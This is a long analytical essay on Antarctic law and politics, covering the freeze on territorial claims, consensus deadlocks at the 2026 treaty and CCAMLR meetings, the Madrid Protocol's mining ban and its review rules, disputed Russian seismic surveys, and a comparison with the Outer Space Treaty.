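Under a freeze, a state that builds a station gains no title to the land, but it still occupies the site. In 2009 China opened Kunlun Station at Dome A, the highest ice dome on the Antarctic plateau, which has an exceptionally clear view of the stars. In 2013 it asked the other consultative parties to create an Antarctic Specially Managed Area around the station and its research sites. Treaty members use such areas to coordinate activities, avoid conflicts and limit damage to the environment. The Strategist's *Deconflicting activities in new frontiers* explains that China wanted a greater say in how the area was run.

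The other parties repeatedly refused China's proposal for a managed area at Dome A, arguing that nobody else was working nearby and so there was nothing to coordinate. China replied that the rules allowed it to take precautions. It then proposed a code of conduct for research there, but other parties pointed out that China could regulate only its own researchers. The parties have created only seven managed areas, partly because some see them as conferring a degree of sovereignty.

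The Strategist blames this refusal for China's later obstruction of unrelated decisions. The timing fits, but Russia has opposed many of the same decisions without a grievance over Dome A, so resentment can be only part of the reason.

In 2025 China and Russia also set out plans to expand their presence in the sector that no state claims. Under Article IV, nothing they build there can support a claim, and China, unlike Russia, has no earlier basis of claim. Both countries would still gain harbours, runways or research sites in a region where few others operate, and would be well placed if the freeze ended.

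### Control without title

Padden argues that states never needed title to exercise imperial power in Antarctica. He defines imperialism as the practice, theory and attitudes that let one political society control territory that is not its own, and this control can be informal. By this definition, imperialism could continue even if Article IV worked perfectly.

His evidence comes from administration and science. Argentina and Chile legally require maps of their countries to include the Antarctic sectors they claim. Some countries stamp the passports of visitors to "their" part of the continent. Britain recognises marriages performed in its sector and named part of it Queen Elizabeth Land in 2012. Science gives states a reason to be present and a way to gain a vote, because a country must show scientific capability before it can become a consultative party. This requirement favours countries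 that can afford polar research. Critics also allege that Russia placed its bases around the edge of the continent to influence access, when other sites would have been better for research.

Science and strategy have long been linked in Antarctica. Beck quotes an official American view from the 1950s that science was "the shield" behind which other activities there took place. *The Antarctic Treaty, Territorial Claims and a Continent for Science* treats mapping, commemoration and base construction as ways states still pursue rival claims.

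One reply is that this kind of control is weak. A state that occupies a site cannot lawfully keep inspectors out of its station or stop a rival from building next door. Padden accepts that research and fishing are unlikely to amount to the effective occupation that sovereignty requires. At Dome A, China had the only station in the area and still could not obtain authority over it.

Keane argues in *Antarctica* that the continent undid the old doctrine of sovereignty, which assumed a single, indivisible power that could decide for everyone within its territory. If he is right, a state that has to share Antarctica with its rivals does not control it the way an empire controlled a colony. Padden reports research that challenges his own emphasis on science as rivalry, including O'Reilly's finding that scientists in Antarctica are acutely aware of environmental concerns.

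Padden's examples vary in strength. Neither a map printed in Buenos Aires nor a passport stamp restricts a Korean scientist, but a station on the best site does restrict others, if only because two stations can't occupy the same ground. The requirement for costly research matters most, because it determines who gets a vote, and a single vote can block a decision.

### Decision by consensus

The treaty has 58 members, of which 29 are consultative parties and can vote. The twelve original signatories have a permanent vote, and the other 17 consultative parties earned theirs through substantial research in Antarctica. The remaining members may attend the annual consultative meetings but cannot block a decision.

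A proposal passes if no consultative party objects. This rule protects each state from decisions it cannot accept, which helped claimants and their rivals to join the same system, but it makes agreement harder as the number of voters grows. If each party had an independent 2% chance of objecting to a proposal, twelve parties would agree 78% of the time ($0.98^{12}$) and 29 parties would agree 56% of the time ($0.98^{29}$). These figures are only illustrative, since real objections are not independent and allies often object together.

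Agreement at a meeting may also not be enough to bring a measure into force. In 2005 the parties adopted an annex on who pays for environmental emergencies such as oil spills, but it cannot take effect until enough governments approve it. Daily Maverick's *Antarctic diplomacy in plain English* (2025) lists nine that had not approved it twenty years later, including Argentina, China, India, Japan and the United States.

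### Hiroshima, May 2026

The consultative parties met in Hiroshima from 11 to 21 May 2026. The best-known proposal was to make the emperor penguin a specially protected species, which would have led to restrictions on shipping and tourism. The International Union for Conservation of Nature had declared the bird endangered in April, mainly because the sea ice it breeds on now breaks up earlier in the year. The *Host Country Communiqué* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) reports that an "overwhelming majority" supported the proposal and that the treaty's scientific advisers had assessed the species under guidelines that the parties' own environmental committee had adopted.

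The meeting's chair told reporters that China "strongly opposed" the designation and that Russia sided with China, according to The Straits Times' *Antarctic talks fail to better protect emperor penguins* (2026). China accepted that the penguins were at risk but considered the new status premature. The parties agreed only to use existing tools, encourage more monitoring and keep discussing the matter. Kobe University's *46 ATCM現地調査報告* (2024) reports that Chinese and Russian opposition had already blocked progress on penguins at the 2024 meeting in Kochi, India.

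Canada, Belarus and Turkey all applied for consultative status without success. The decision is officially based on each applicant's research, but in practice any consultative party can refuse for any reason. Ukraine has blocked Belarus, while China and Russia have blocked Canada, according to Daily Maverick (2026). In 2024 Western states cited the political situation as their reason for refusing Belarus. Research is therefore necessary for a vote but no longer sufficient, so applicants face a second barrier in addition to the one Padden criticises.

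The war in Ukraine also divided the parties at the meeting. Ukraine demanded the release of Leonid Pshenichnov, a marine biologist whom Russian authorities had detained in Crimea, and Russia answered that the authorities there were acting lawfully. Based on information from Ukraine, Daily Maverick's *Hiroshima to Hazyview diplomacy cracks* (2026) lists 17 consultative parties that supported Ukraine. They include five of the seven claimant states but not Argentina, Chile or the United States, so the division did not match the old one between states that claim territory and states that reject those claims.

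Much routine work continued. The parties created two protected areas on land, one of them proposed by Ukraine and covering five sites in Collins Bay, and revised the plans for thirteen others. They adopted a resolution on exchanging information and continued work on rules for tourism, which brought almost 120,000 visitors in the 2024–25 season. They also welcomed an American report on inspections of Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations in January 2026. Inspection still works between rivals, despite open hostility elsewhere.

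### Ten years without a new marine reserve

The marine commission's 27 members (26 states and the European Union) also decide by consensus. In 2009 the commission committed to a network of marine reserves. It has created two, the second in the Ross Sea in 2016. Heath (2026) reports in *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica* that the commission's meeting of 19–30 October 2026 was the tenth in a row to end without another.

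Argentina and Chile made the main proposal, for a reserve of 456,000 square kilometres near the Antarctic Peninsula. They can work together on it despite their overlapping claims, partly because a reserve would not strengthen either country's title. China and Russia blocked the proposal, according to UA.News' *CCAMLR fails to agree on marine protected areas and krill rules* (2026).

The area is also the centre of fishing for krill, the small crustaceans that penguins, seals and whales eat. Russia argues that tying krill rules to a reserve has no legal or scientific basis, according to Fishnews' *Россия отстаивала свои интересы на сессии АНТКОМ*. Newsinfo's *Криль оказался между сетями и запретами* (2026) reports that Russia's fisheries institute sees conservation as often a pretext for closing potential fishing grounds.

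China also proposed its own reserve, in an area off East Antarctica that Soviet explorers named the Cosmonauts Sea. Walters (2026) notes in *China's Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name* that China and Russia had blocked most proposals for reserves over the previous 15 years or so. China separately suggested limiting the size and duration of all reserves and allowing fishing inside them. Because decisions require consensus, a limit on duration would let any single member end a reserve by refusing to renew it.

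This has already happened to a rule on krill. Since 1991 the commission has capped the catch in the Atlantic part of the Southern Ocean at 620,000 tonnes a year, and in 2009 it added a temporary measure that spread the catch across several areas. *China and Russia Threaten a Fundamental Principle of the Antarctic Treaty* (Bloom, Press and Goldsworthy, 2024) describes how the two countries blocked the measure's renewal in 2024, so boats may now take the whole amount from one place. The catch reached the cap in 2025 and 2026, and the season closed early each time.

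### Why deadlock leaves the freeze in place

Kelly argues in *Antarctica beyond Consensus* that members increasingly use consensus, which once enabled restraint, to delay and block decisions. The record in Hiroshima and Hobart supports this. But the effect of a deadlock depends on which rules apply when members can't agree.

| Matter | What happens without agreement |
|---|---|
| Special status for emperor penguins | Existing protection continues |
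| Votes for Canada, Belarus and Turkey | They remain members without a vote |
| Reserve near the Antarctic Peninsula | Fishing continues under existing limits |
| Measure spreading the krill catch | It expired in 2024 |
| Freeze on territorial claims | It continues |

The freeze has no end date, so a state that objects to it cannot end it by withholding consent. The temporary krill measure, by contrast, needed everyone's agreement to continue. The veto that blocks a new reserve would also block an amendment to Article IV.

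The freeze itself would be failing if a state announced a new claim, if governments began to treat bases built since 1961 as evidence of title, or if a state closed its stations to inspectors. The disputes of 2026 were about wildlife, fishing, votes and a detained scientist. They are serious failures for a system meant to protect the Antarctic environment, but none changed any state's legal position on territory.

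Deadlock could still weaken the freeze indirectly. If members stay because they fear the alternative, they have less to lose by leaving when the treaty produces fewer useful decisions. A state that cares most about conservation, or one that keeps failing to get a vote, might eventually look for another forum. New Zealand, a claimant state, had not reached that point after the Hiroshima meeting. Its government stated in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *New Zealand reaffirms commitment to Antarctica at annual meetings* (2026) that the treaty system still protects and advances its interests.

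## The mining ban and its record

The negotiators of the Antarctic Treaty considered minerals in 1959 but decided it was too early to regulate them, according to *Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, a chapter of the US State Department's treaty handbook. The freeze on claims did not fill this gap, because although states can do research side by side without agreeing on who owns the land, a mining licence needs either an owner to grant it or an agreed substitute. The treaty parties first tried to create a substitute, and when that failed they banned mining.

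### Why the freeze left minerals unsettled

A mining company may spend years and a great deal of money on a deposit before it earns anything, so it wants an exclusive right that others will respect. Outside Antarctica, that right usually comes from the state that governs the territory, which also sets safety rules, collects royalties and keeps rivals out. Article IV leaves open which state that is in Antarctica. The United States would consider void any licence Australia issued for a mine in the sector Australia claims, while Australia would consider a company mining there under an American licence to be taking Australian ore. On the Antarctic Peninsula, a company could obtain licences from Britain, Argentina and Chile, and the 22 consultative parties without claims might still recognise none of them.

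Mining also removes resources that a later settlement could not give back. A research station leaves the land for its eventual owner, but a company can pump an oil field only once. Article IV would stop the pumping from creating any sovereignty, but the eventual owner would still lose the oil.

Mining in Antarctica became a practical question in 1970, when geophysical companies asked about prospecting in the surrounding seas. In 1977 the consultative parties urged their nationals and other states not to explore for or extract minerals while the parties worked on agreed rules. Scientists they consulted thought the environmental risks were great, but not great enough to rule out mining from the start. In 1981 the parties agreed to negotiate because they feared that a major discovery without agreed rules could weaken the whole treaty system (US Office of Technology Assessment, *Polar Prospects*,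 1989).

### How the 1988 convention would have licensed mining

After six years of talks, 33 states adopted the Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities (CRAMRA) in Wellington on 2 June 1988. It repeated the substance of Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, so it left ownership undecided. The convention's institutions would have acted in place of an owner. A company could have applied to them only through a member state, which would have sponsored it, supervised its work and defended its interests in meetings.

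| Stage | What the company could do | Who had to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Prospecting | Survey and take samples, drilling no deeper than 25 metres in most cases | Only the sponsoring state |
| Opening an area | Nothing yet, but states could then apply to explore there on a company's behalf | Every member of a central commission |
| Exploration | Evaluate a particular deposit, including by deep drilling | A regulatory committee for that area |
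| Development | Extract and sell the minerals | The same committee, through a second permit |

Each regulatory committee would have had ten core members, four claimant states and six non-claimants. Any state that claimed the area would have had a seat, as would the United States and the Soviet Union, the two states with a recognised basis of claim. To approve the contract for a mine, the committee would have needed a two-thirds majority that included more than half of each group. If only the ten core members voted, two claimants or three non-claimants could therefore have blocked a mine.

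The Office of Technology Assessment notes that no earlier Antarctic agreement had given claimant states special rights because they were claimants. A claimant had a seat on the committee, could insist that the committee consult it on applications in its sector, and could argue for special treatment when the commission distributed surplus revenue. In return, it gave up any prospect of owning the minerals there exclusively. States without claims accepted a committee in which claimants had votes out of proportion to their number.

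Mining would have been forbidden unless these bodies authorised it. Under the 1980 convention on marine life, by contrast, boats may fish unless a rule stops them. Exploration also could not have begun until the parties had negotiated and ratified a separate agreement on who would pay for environmental damage. The Office of Technology Assessment expected these requirements to make mining difficult to start, but also reported that companies preferred demanding rules to none.

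### Why Australia and France refused

To take effect, CRAMRA needed ratification by sixteen of the twenty consultative parties that had adopted it, including all seven claimant states. Any one claimant could therefore block it, and two claimants did so in 1989.

Waller's *Death of a Treaty* (1989) follows the convention's collapse month by month. In April the French prime minister, Michel Rocard, complained that the convention only pretended to control mining strictly, though France still hoped to renegotiate it. In May the Australian prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that his country would not sign. He conceded that a convention could be better than none, but found it incompatible with his government's "absolute commitment" to no mining (PM Transcripts, an Australian archive of prime ministers' statements). By August the two governments were campaigning together to make Antarctica a wilderness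 reserve.

Both leaders faced pressure at home. The French ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau collected a million signatures against the convention, then went to Australia to lobby Hawke. The Australian Senate passed a motion against the convention, and the opposition leader, John Howard, also opposed mining. Hawke's foreign and environment ministers had supported the convention, and he acted against officials' advice, according to The Strategist's *The Madrid Protocol at 25*.

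Hawke argued mainly that CRAMRA allowed prospecting at once and laid out a path to mining, while giving a "dangerous illusion" of environmental protection (PM Transcripts). Chris Beeby, the New Zealand diplomat who had chaired the negotiations, disagreed. He said the convention already amounted to a "total and timeless prohibition" that any one member could maintain, because every member of the commission had to agree before an area could be opened. He called the Australian alternative an "unachievable utopia". Britain told Hawke it still intended to ratify CRAMRA as the best protection available (Hansard (1989)). The US State Department considered mining inevitable and preferred regulated mining to a legal vacuum.

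Beeby was right that the voting rule would have let Australia join the convention and refuse every application for as long as it liked. But it would have had to refuse each one separately, over the objections of companies that had already paid for surveys and the governments that had sponsored them. Under a ban, anyone who wanted to mine would first have to persuade the other parties to change a treaty.

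Nineteen states signed CRAMRA, according to a list from the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, and none ratified it. Waller concluded at the time that a revised version was the most feasible option. Instead, on 4 October 1991, the consultative parties adopted the Madrid Protocol, which banned mining altogether. American negotiators insisted on a withdrawal clause, according to Daily Maverick (2025), and it became part of Article 25.

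### What the ban covers and how states can change it

Article 7 of the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991) bans mining in a single sentence: "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited." The protocol took effect on 14 January 1998, once all 26 states that had been consultative parties in 1991 had ratified it. States cannot exempt themselves from particular articles when they join. Any state that wants to become a consultative party, with a vote in Antarctic decisions, must first accept the protocol and therefore the ban.

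Article 25 provides two ways of changing the protocol. One has been available since the protocol took effect, and the other can be used from 14 January 2048, fifty years later.

| | At any time | Through a review conference, from January 2048 |
|---|---|---|
| To begin | Any consultative party may propose a change | Any consultative party may request a conference |
| To adopt the change | Every consultative party must agree | A majority of all parties to the protocol must agree, including three-quarters of the original 26 |
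| To bring it into force | Every consultative party must ratify it | Three-quarters of consultative parties must ratify it, including all of the original 26 |

The change in 2048 is limited because an amendment would still need ratification by all 26 original states, so each in effect keeps its veto over the final result. Only the three states that became consultative parties later would lose theirs. To adopt an amendment, a conference would need the votes of at least 20 of the original states (three-quarters of 26, rounded up), so seven could block it at that stage. The requirement that three-quarters of all consultative parties ratify would add nothing today, since three-quarters of 29 rounds up to 22, fewer than the 26 already required. It would begin to matter only if the number of consultative parties reached 35.

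Any change to the ban must also satisfy Article 25(5)(a), under which the ban continues unless a binding legal regime for Antarctic minerals is in force. That regime must include an agreed way to decide whether any mining is acceptable and on what terms, and it must fully safeguard the interests of all the states that Article IV protects. To delete Article 7, a conference would therefore have to provide a regime that does what CRAMRA was meant to do, and the negotiators would again need a substitute for an owner that both claimants and non-claimants could accept.

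It is less clear how this condition applies before 2048. The sentence that keeps the ban in place until a minerals regime exists has no date, so as worded it applies now, but the sentence about what an amendment must include refers only to review conferences. The ambiguity matters little in practice, because 29 states that all agreed to lift the ban could amend the condition at the same time.

### Leaving the protocol

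Article 25(5)(b) allows a party to withdraw from the protocol only if a review conference has adopted a change to the ban and that change has not taken effect within three years. The withdrawal takes effect two years after the party gives notice. If a conference adopted a minerals regime in June 2049, for example, and one of the original 26 states refused to ratify it, other states could give notice from June 2052 and leave from June 2054. Even if a conference met and voted on the first possible day, no party could leave by this route before January 2053.

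A state that wants to mine cannot use the withdrawal clause on its own. A majority of all parties and 20 of the original states would first have to vote to adopt a minerals regime. If seven of the original states voted against it, the regime would not be adopted and no state could use the clause to withdraw.

However, the clause weakens the veto at the ratification stage. A single state can stop a new regime from taking effect, but the others can leave the protocol once the five years have passed. Twenty states could vote for mining and, if one of the 26 refused to ratify, leave together. The most dependable protection for the ban is therefore a group of at least seven original states willing to oppose mining at the conference.

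States that left the protocol would still belong to the Antarctic Treaty and so would still be subject to the freeze. As in the 1970s, they would be free to permit mining but could not issue a licence that everyone would recognise. A government might instead try to leave the Antarctic Treaty, which has its own review and withdrawal procedure. The protocol supplements that treaty but has no clause on what would happen to a state's duties under the ban if it left the treaty and not the protocol.

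### The belief that the ban ends in 2048

If nobody requests a review conference under Article 25 in 2048, the mining ban continues, but many people have read the provision as an expiry date. A World Economic Forum article (2018), for example, suggested that in 2048 the consultative parties could reject the rules against mining and start stripping the continent of its minerals. The article quoted the clause on review conferences correctly, but its conclusion left out the votes, the ratifications and the minerals regime that would have to come first.

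The consultative parties could lift the ban this year if they all agreed. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* corrects both the belief that the ban expires in 2048 and the belief that it cannot be lifted before then. It adds that the review is not automatic.

In 2016, all 29 consultative parties adopted a US-initiated resolution declaring their "firm commitment" to keep the mining ban, partly because of inaccurate reports that it would expire, according to Maritime Professional's *ATCM Reaffirm Commitment to Ban on Mining in Antarctica* (2016). They reaffirmed the ban in Helsinki in June 2023, in a declaration that warns against the myth that it will expire in 2048. Daily Maverick's *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* notes that the declaration is not binding.

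Daily Maverick (2024) fairly counters official reassurances by pointing out that a ban with no expiry date can still end, and that a single state can call a review. That state could force a public debate about mining and make others declare their positions, even if it had little chance of changing the law.

The false belief that the mining ban lapses in 2048 could also do some harm. A government that holds it has a reason to look for minerals before then, and its rivals may then do the same.

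### The Russian surveys

Nobody is known to have mined Antarctica commercially. The main doubts about compliance concern Rosgeo, Russia's state geological company, whose Polar Marine Geosurvey Expedition surveys the Southern Ocean from the ship *Akademik Alexander Karpinsky*. Daily Maverick, which has investigated the voyages since 2021, reports that Rosgeo has covered 4.5 million square kilometres. Russian state sources have claimed that the seabed off East Antarctica holds 70 billion tons of hydrocarbons, or about 500 billion barrels. This is not a proven reserve, because a seismic survey can show where oil might have collected but not how much is there or whether anyone could recover it.

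The most disputed voyage took place in the summer of 2024–25. Russia described it in a five-page report to the consultative meeting in Hiroshima in May 2026. The report listed seismic, magnetic and gravity measurements and sonar mapping of the seabed at two sites, one between the Amundsen and Ross seas and the other in the Bellingshausen Sea. Alan Hemmings, a specialist in Antarctic politics at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, told Daily Maverick that the first site lies off the unclaimed sector.

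Some 4,800 position reports from the ship's tracking signals between May 2024 and December 2025 all place it at St Petersburg. The Estonian Navy said in December 2025 that its own surveillance showed the ship had not left Russian waters since May 2024. In June 2026 Daily Maverick alleged that the ship had broadcast false positions while secretly prospecting for oil and gas.

The two accounts of where the ship was cannot both be right. Russia had little reason to invent a survey in a document its rivals would read, so the tracking data are probably wrong. The ship's signals had also been false earlier, in September 2024, when they showed it in Tallinn. An Estonian maritime official confirmed to Daily Maverick that this position was fake.

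The motive for any concealment of the voyage is less certain. The United States had sanctioned the ship in February 2024, which gave its operators a reason to hide it from ports and authorities whatever it was doing in Antarctica. But Daily Maverick reports that in February 2023, a year before the sanctions, the ship appeared to be heading from Cape Town to Tallinn when it was actually sailing to Antarctica. Environmentalists in Cape Town were protesting against its voyages that season. Under Article 7, the survey's legality depends on whether it was scientific research, not on whether the ship was hiding from protesters or sanctions.

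Russia's Hiroshima report presented the voyage as research, and Rosgeo had earlier told Daily Maverick that its work was lawful science. But the expedition's diaries contain nearly twenty references since 2018 to the oil, gas or mineral potential of the unclaimed sector. At a meeting in St Petersburg in May 2019, staff reviewed a survey between the same two seas whose stated objective was to assess the "mineral resource potential" of Antarctica and its surrounding seas. The methods listed in the meeting's minutes closely match those in the Hiroshima report.

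Russia joined the 2023 reaffirmation of the ban even as this work continued. On 12 February 2026 Jim Risch, chair of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, accused Russia of violating the treaty with its search for oil and gas. allAfrica's *US Senate Chair* describes this as Washington's first public accusation that the surveys break international law. Risch was speaking at a confirmation hearing for Wesley Brooks, the nominee for the State Department post that covers Antarctica, and told him to make the matter an enforcement priority. The accusation came from a senator rather than the administration, which seemed unsure whether any breach would be of the Antarctic Treaty or of the protocol.

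Suspicion over the surveys may also be straining the freeze on claims. Hemmings thinks the *Karpinsky*'s work has added to "paranoia" about the stations that Russia and China plan in the unclaimed sector. In April 2026 the head of a satellite communications company wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* urging President Trump to claim that sector for the United States. He wrongly argued that the treaty allowed new claims.

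### Why research and prospecting are hard to tell apart

In a seismic survey, a ship sends pulses of sound into the seabed and records the echoes from layers of rock. A geologist can use the echoes to work out how Antarctica separated from other continents, and an oil company can use them to find thick sediments in which oil may have formed. The handbook on the treaty system describes some research methods as "virtually indistinguishable" from those used in prospecting.

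CRAMRA distinguished prospecting from scientific research by purpose. It defined prospecting as work "aimed at identifying areas of mineral resource potential" and excluded scientific research from its rules. The protocol bans mineral activity and exempts scientific research but defines neither. If purpose is the only test, the expedition diaries are strong evidence against Russia. But this test depends on what people write down, and an organisation that expects outsiders to read its diaries can describe the same voyage as a study of the Earth's crust. After protests over the 2022–23 season, the expedition stopped reporting the ship's movements on its website.

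The handbook's test is instead how the work is done. Scientists have to announce their expeditions in advance and make their observations freely available. Daily Maverick argues that Rosgeo may be failing the second requirement, because the results of six surveys in the Weddell Sea since 2011 have not been published. But scientists affiliated with Rosgeo published a peer-reviewed paper in 2020 on the oil-generating potential of the seas off East Antarctica. That paper meets the openness requirement even though its subject is oil. Publishing such results also helps any company that might want to drill there, though it deprives the surveyors of an exclusive advantage.

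Inspectors can do little to settle the matter at sea. Under Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty, which *Polar Prospects* reprints, they may board ships only where the ships load or unload cargo or people in Antarctica. A survey ship that never lands anyone there can avoid inspection. Even if inspectors did board, they would find the same equipment on a research ship as on one looking for oil.

A tribunal could still decide whether a survey was scientific. Under the *1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1991), a state that thinks another is breaking Article 7 can ask for consultations. If they have not agreed on a way to resolve the dispute after twelve months, either side can take it to binding arbitration or, if both have chosen it, to the International Court of Justice. Neither body may rule on territorial claims, but it would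 not need to do so to judge a survey. No state is known to have brought such a case against Russia, perhaps partly because a ruling narrow enough to stop the *Karpinsky* might also restrict other countries' geologists.

### Damage that nobody has to pay for

The parties have also been slow to agree on who pays for accidents. Article 16 of the protocol committed them to writing liability rules. The 2005 annex on environmental emergencies would make an expedition's organisers pay for the response if they failed to respond themselves. They would be liable without proof of fault, up to a limit. For a ship of 30,000 tons, that limit would be about 2.6 billion yen, according to the Japanese newspaper Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026).

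The annex cannot take effect until all 28 states that were consultative parties in 2005 approve it. Japan's cabinet decided to approve it on 24 November 2026. Eight others have yet to do so: Argentina, Belgium, Brazil, Bulgaria, China, India, South Korea and the United States, whose companies ran 312 of the 583 tourist voyages in the 2024–25 season.

CRAMRA's drafters had also found liability one of the hardest subjects, but mining could not have started under that convention until states agreed on it. Expeditions and cruises continue under the protocol even though its liability annex is not yet in force, and the state that cleans up after an accident may have to bear the cost.

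### Has the ban restrained anyone?

The mining ban may not have restrained anyone, because cost might have been enough to prevent mining in Antarctica. Nobody mined there between 1961, when the treaty took effect, and 1977, when the parties first called for restraint, although no Antarctic rule prohibited it. According to a 1979 report to a US Senate committee, quoted by Waller, deep water, ice, severe weather, transport and the short working season would make production prohibitively expensive. British Petroleum, Gulf Oil and others had shown interest in looking for oil, and one estimate put 45 billion barrels under the continental shelf of West Antarctica, but other experts doubted that there was anything worth extracting.

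The cost estimate is nearly fifty years old, and offshore drilling has advanced a great deal since. Even so, the absence of mining since 1998 says little about the strength of the ban. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that without the ban there would have been a 10% chance of someone starting a mine by now. If the ban is fully effective, the chance of seeing no mine is 100%. If it has no effect, the chance is still 90%. The evidence therefore favours an effective ban by a ratio of only

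$$\frac{1}{0.9} \approx 1.11$$

Someone who initially thought the ban was equally likely to be effective or ineffective should now put the chance that it is effective at about 53%. If mining had been profitable enough to give an 80% chance of a mine without an effective ban, the absence of mines would raise that figure to 83%. The record is therefore good evidence of the ban's effectiveness only if somebody had a strong reason to mine.

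Prospecting is a slightly better test of the ban than mining because it costs much less. CRAMRA would have let companies begin prospecting as soon as it took effect, and some had already shown interest. Since the ban took effect, the best-documented surveys with a mineral purpose have come from a state company that calls its work science. This suggests the ban may have discouraged private prospecting, though the companies could have lost interest for commercial reasons.

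Russia's behaviour is mixed evidence of the ban's effect. The ban has not stopped it from carrying out surveys that would be useful to a mining company. Yet Russia defends the surveys as research and has repeatedly endorsed the ban, which suggests that it sees some adverse consequences in breaking the rule openly. If it hid the *Karpinsky* to avoid accusations of prospecting, that would be further evidence of this concern. But a survey is also a cheap way to prepare for a change in the rules, and a government could find the information worth having even if it thought the ban unlikely ever to end.

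Better evidence would be a project that was projected to be profitable but that a company or ministry dropped because of Article 7. A comparison with the Arctic could also help. If oil companies drilled in Arctic waters with similar ice, depth and transport costs but stayed away from promising Antarctic sites, cost alone would not explain the difference. The clearest sign that the ban had failed would be a state drilling to measure the size of a deposit, or privately selling its survey results to companies that hoped to extract the oil.

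## How space law differs from a freeze

The comparison between Antarctica and space is slightly older than the Antarctic Treaty. In March 1959, nine months before twelve states signed the treaty, Jessup and Taubenfeld (1959) drew attention to the political similarities in *Controls for Outer Space and the Antarctic Analogy*. They could not have recommended copying the freeze on claims, because states had not yet agreed to it. They wrote about international control, with chapters on shared administration and international organisations, then on Antarctica, and finally on space.

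Their companion article, *Outer Space, Antarctica, and the United Nations* (1959), records an early difficulty with the analogy. Argentina's representative insisted on changing a draft text so that nobody could read it as treating Antarctica as *res communis*, something open to everyone that no state can own. No government had a similar objection about the Moon. This is the main reason the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans territorial claims, while the Antarctic Treaty only freezes them.

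### What the drafters took from Antarctica

Herman Phleger, who led the American delegation at the Antarctic conference, told Congress that the new treaty was a precedent for "the law of space" (Wilson Center, *Antarctic Arms Control at 60*). On 22 September 1960 President Eisenhower proposed applying the treaty's principles to space (Guido 2022, *How the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 Influenced the Outer Space Treaty*). Two years later the legal subcommittee of the UN's space committee called the treaty an "excellent precedent". Padden reports that its members also cited Jessup and Taubenfeld in their debates.

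Some officials wanted to postpone the rules themselves. *The Province of All Mankind* (Buono 2025) describes how the State Department's legal adviser, Loftus Becker, preferred to let technology and politics develop first, because hasty rules could cause conflict. Other lawyers argued that governments should ban the worst outcomes before anyone had an interest in them, and often cited the atomic bomb as a case where the law had come too late. Their approach largely prevailed, and the resulting treaty is fairly clear about what states may not do in space but vague about how they should share it.

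The Soviet probe Luna 9 made the first soft landing on the Moon in early 1966. The State Department worried that claims there would spread existing conflicts beyond Earth and restrict American access. On 7 May President Johnson proposed a treaty, and in June the two superpowers submitted drafts that agreed on most points. Buono attributes much of this agreement to copying, sometimes word for word, from earlier texts on space and Antarctica.

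The Antarctic Treaty bans nuclear weapons tests and military bases in Antarctica, and the Outer Space Treaty bans them on celestial bodies. Both treaties protect scientific research, but the inspection rules are weaker in space. The United States wanted "full access at all times" to bases on the Moon, as in Antarctica, but the Soviet Union insisted on reciprocity, and the final text also requires reasonable advance notice.

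The American draft covered only celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered space in general. The Americans accepted the wider scope because it did not interfere with their plans. As a result, the ban on appropriation has no outer boundary, and its wording covers a planet around another star as much as the Moon.

Liberia's president, William Tubman, wanted states to stop exploring space for up to ten years. He thought human knowledge had often advanced faster than understanding, with terrible results, and that people owed it to themselves "to pause and reflect". His reasoning resembles the case for a long reflection, although his moratorium would have stopped exploration itself. The Outer Space Treaty did not include the moratorium.

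### An outright ban

Under Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, the seven existing territorial claims still stand. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, which Sandler (2025) quotes in full in *Governing Outer Space*, instead makes outer space "not subject to national appropriation" by a claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or "by any other means". Guido makes a common mistake in writing that states decided in 1959 that no country could claim sovereignty over any part of Antarctica, and then put the same rule into the space treaty.

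| | Article IV, Antarctic Treaty | Article II, Outer Space Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier claims by states | Stand, neither accepted nor given up | There were none |
| New claims | Barred while the treaty is in force | Barred |
| Bases | Allowed, but give no title | Allowed, but give no title |
| Who owns the territory | Left open | No state can |
| Who owns extracted minerals | Left open | Disputed |

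A ban on claims was possible in space because no government had to surrender anything it already held. Chile had refused to pool its Antarctic rights in 1948 partly because its public would not have accepted it, but no government had voters who thought of the Moon as national territory. The best-known claimant to space was James Mangan, a private individual from Chicago who, according to newspaper reports cited in Buono's notes, claimed all of outer space in January 1949.

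By agreeing to a ban, the two superpowers gave up the chance to claim the Moon later. But in 1966 neither could be sure of getting there first, so the ban also protected each of them in case the other did. The timing was good, because a government that had already landed and found something valuable would have had more to lose.

The lack of earlier claims in space also affects any later division. When the treaty parties designed a licensing system for Antarctic mining in 1988, they knew which states had special interests and gave them seats on the committees. In space, nobody needs to be compensated for giving up a claim, but there is also no accepted list of who should take part in the negotiations.

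If the Outer Space Treaty ended, no state would have an earlier claim to resume, as the Antarctic claimants would, and states with bases might be the only ones with grounds for a claim. Article II bars appropriation through occupation but, unlike Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, has no separate rule that denies legal weight to acts done while the treaty is in force. States deciding whether to build bases in space therefore have less assurance that a physical presence will not count toward a later claim.

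The ban may outlast the treaty if it has become customary law, which arises when states consistently follow a practice and believe the law requires it. Customary law can bind states that are not parties to the treaty, though a government that wanted to keep a valuable base would have strong reason to dispute the rule.

### Companies as landowners

Some lawyers argue that Article II does not apply to private owners because it forbids only *national* appropriation. Sandler reports a related view among historians, that the drafters omitted private actors because they thought only states could reach space. But Article VI makes states responsible for what "non-governmental entities" do in space and requires states to authorise and supervise them. The drafters had therefore considered companies, even if they did not expect many.

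According to the argument against private landownership, a state that recognises private title to land in space appropriates the land by "other means". A company with title to a crater can ask a court to remove trespassers. If an American court ordered the removal of a Chinese lander, the United States would be using its authority to exclude other countries from part of the Moon, which is close to what a sovereign does. Without a state's recognition, a company's title is no better than Mangan's was.

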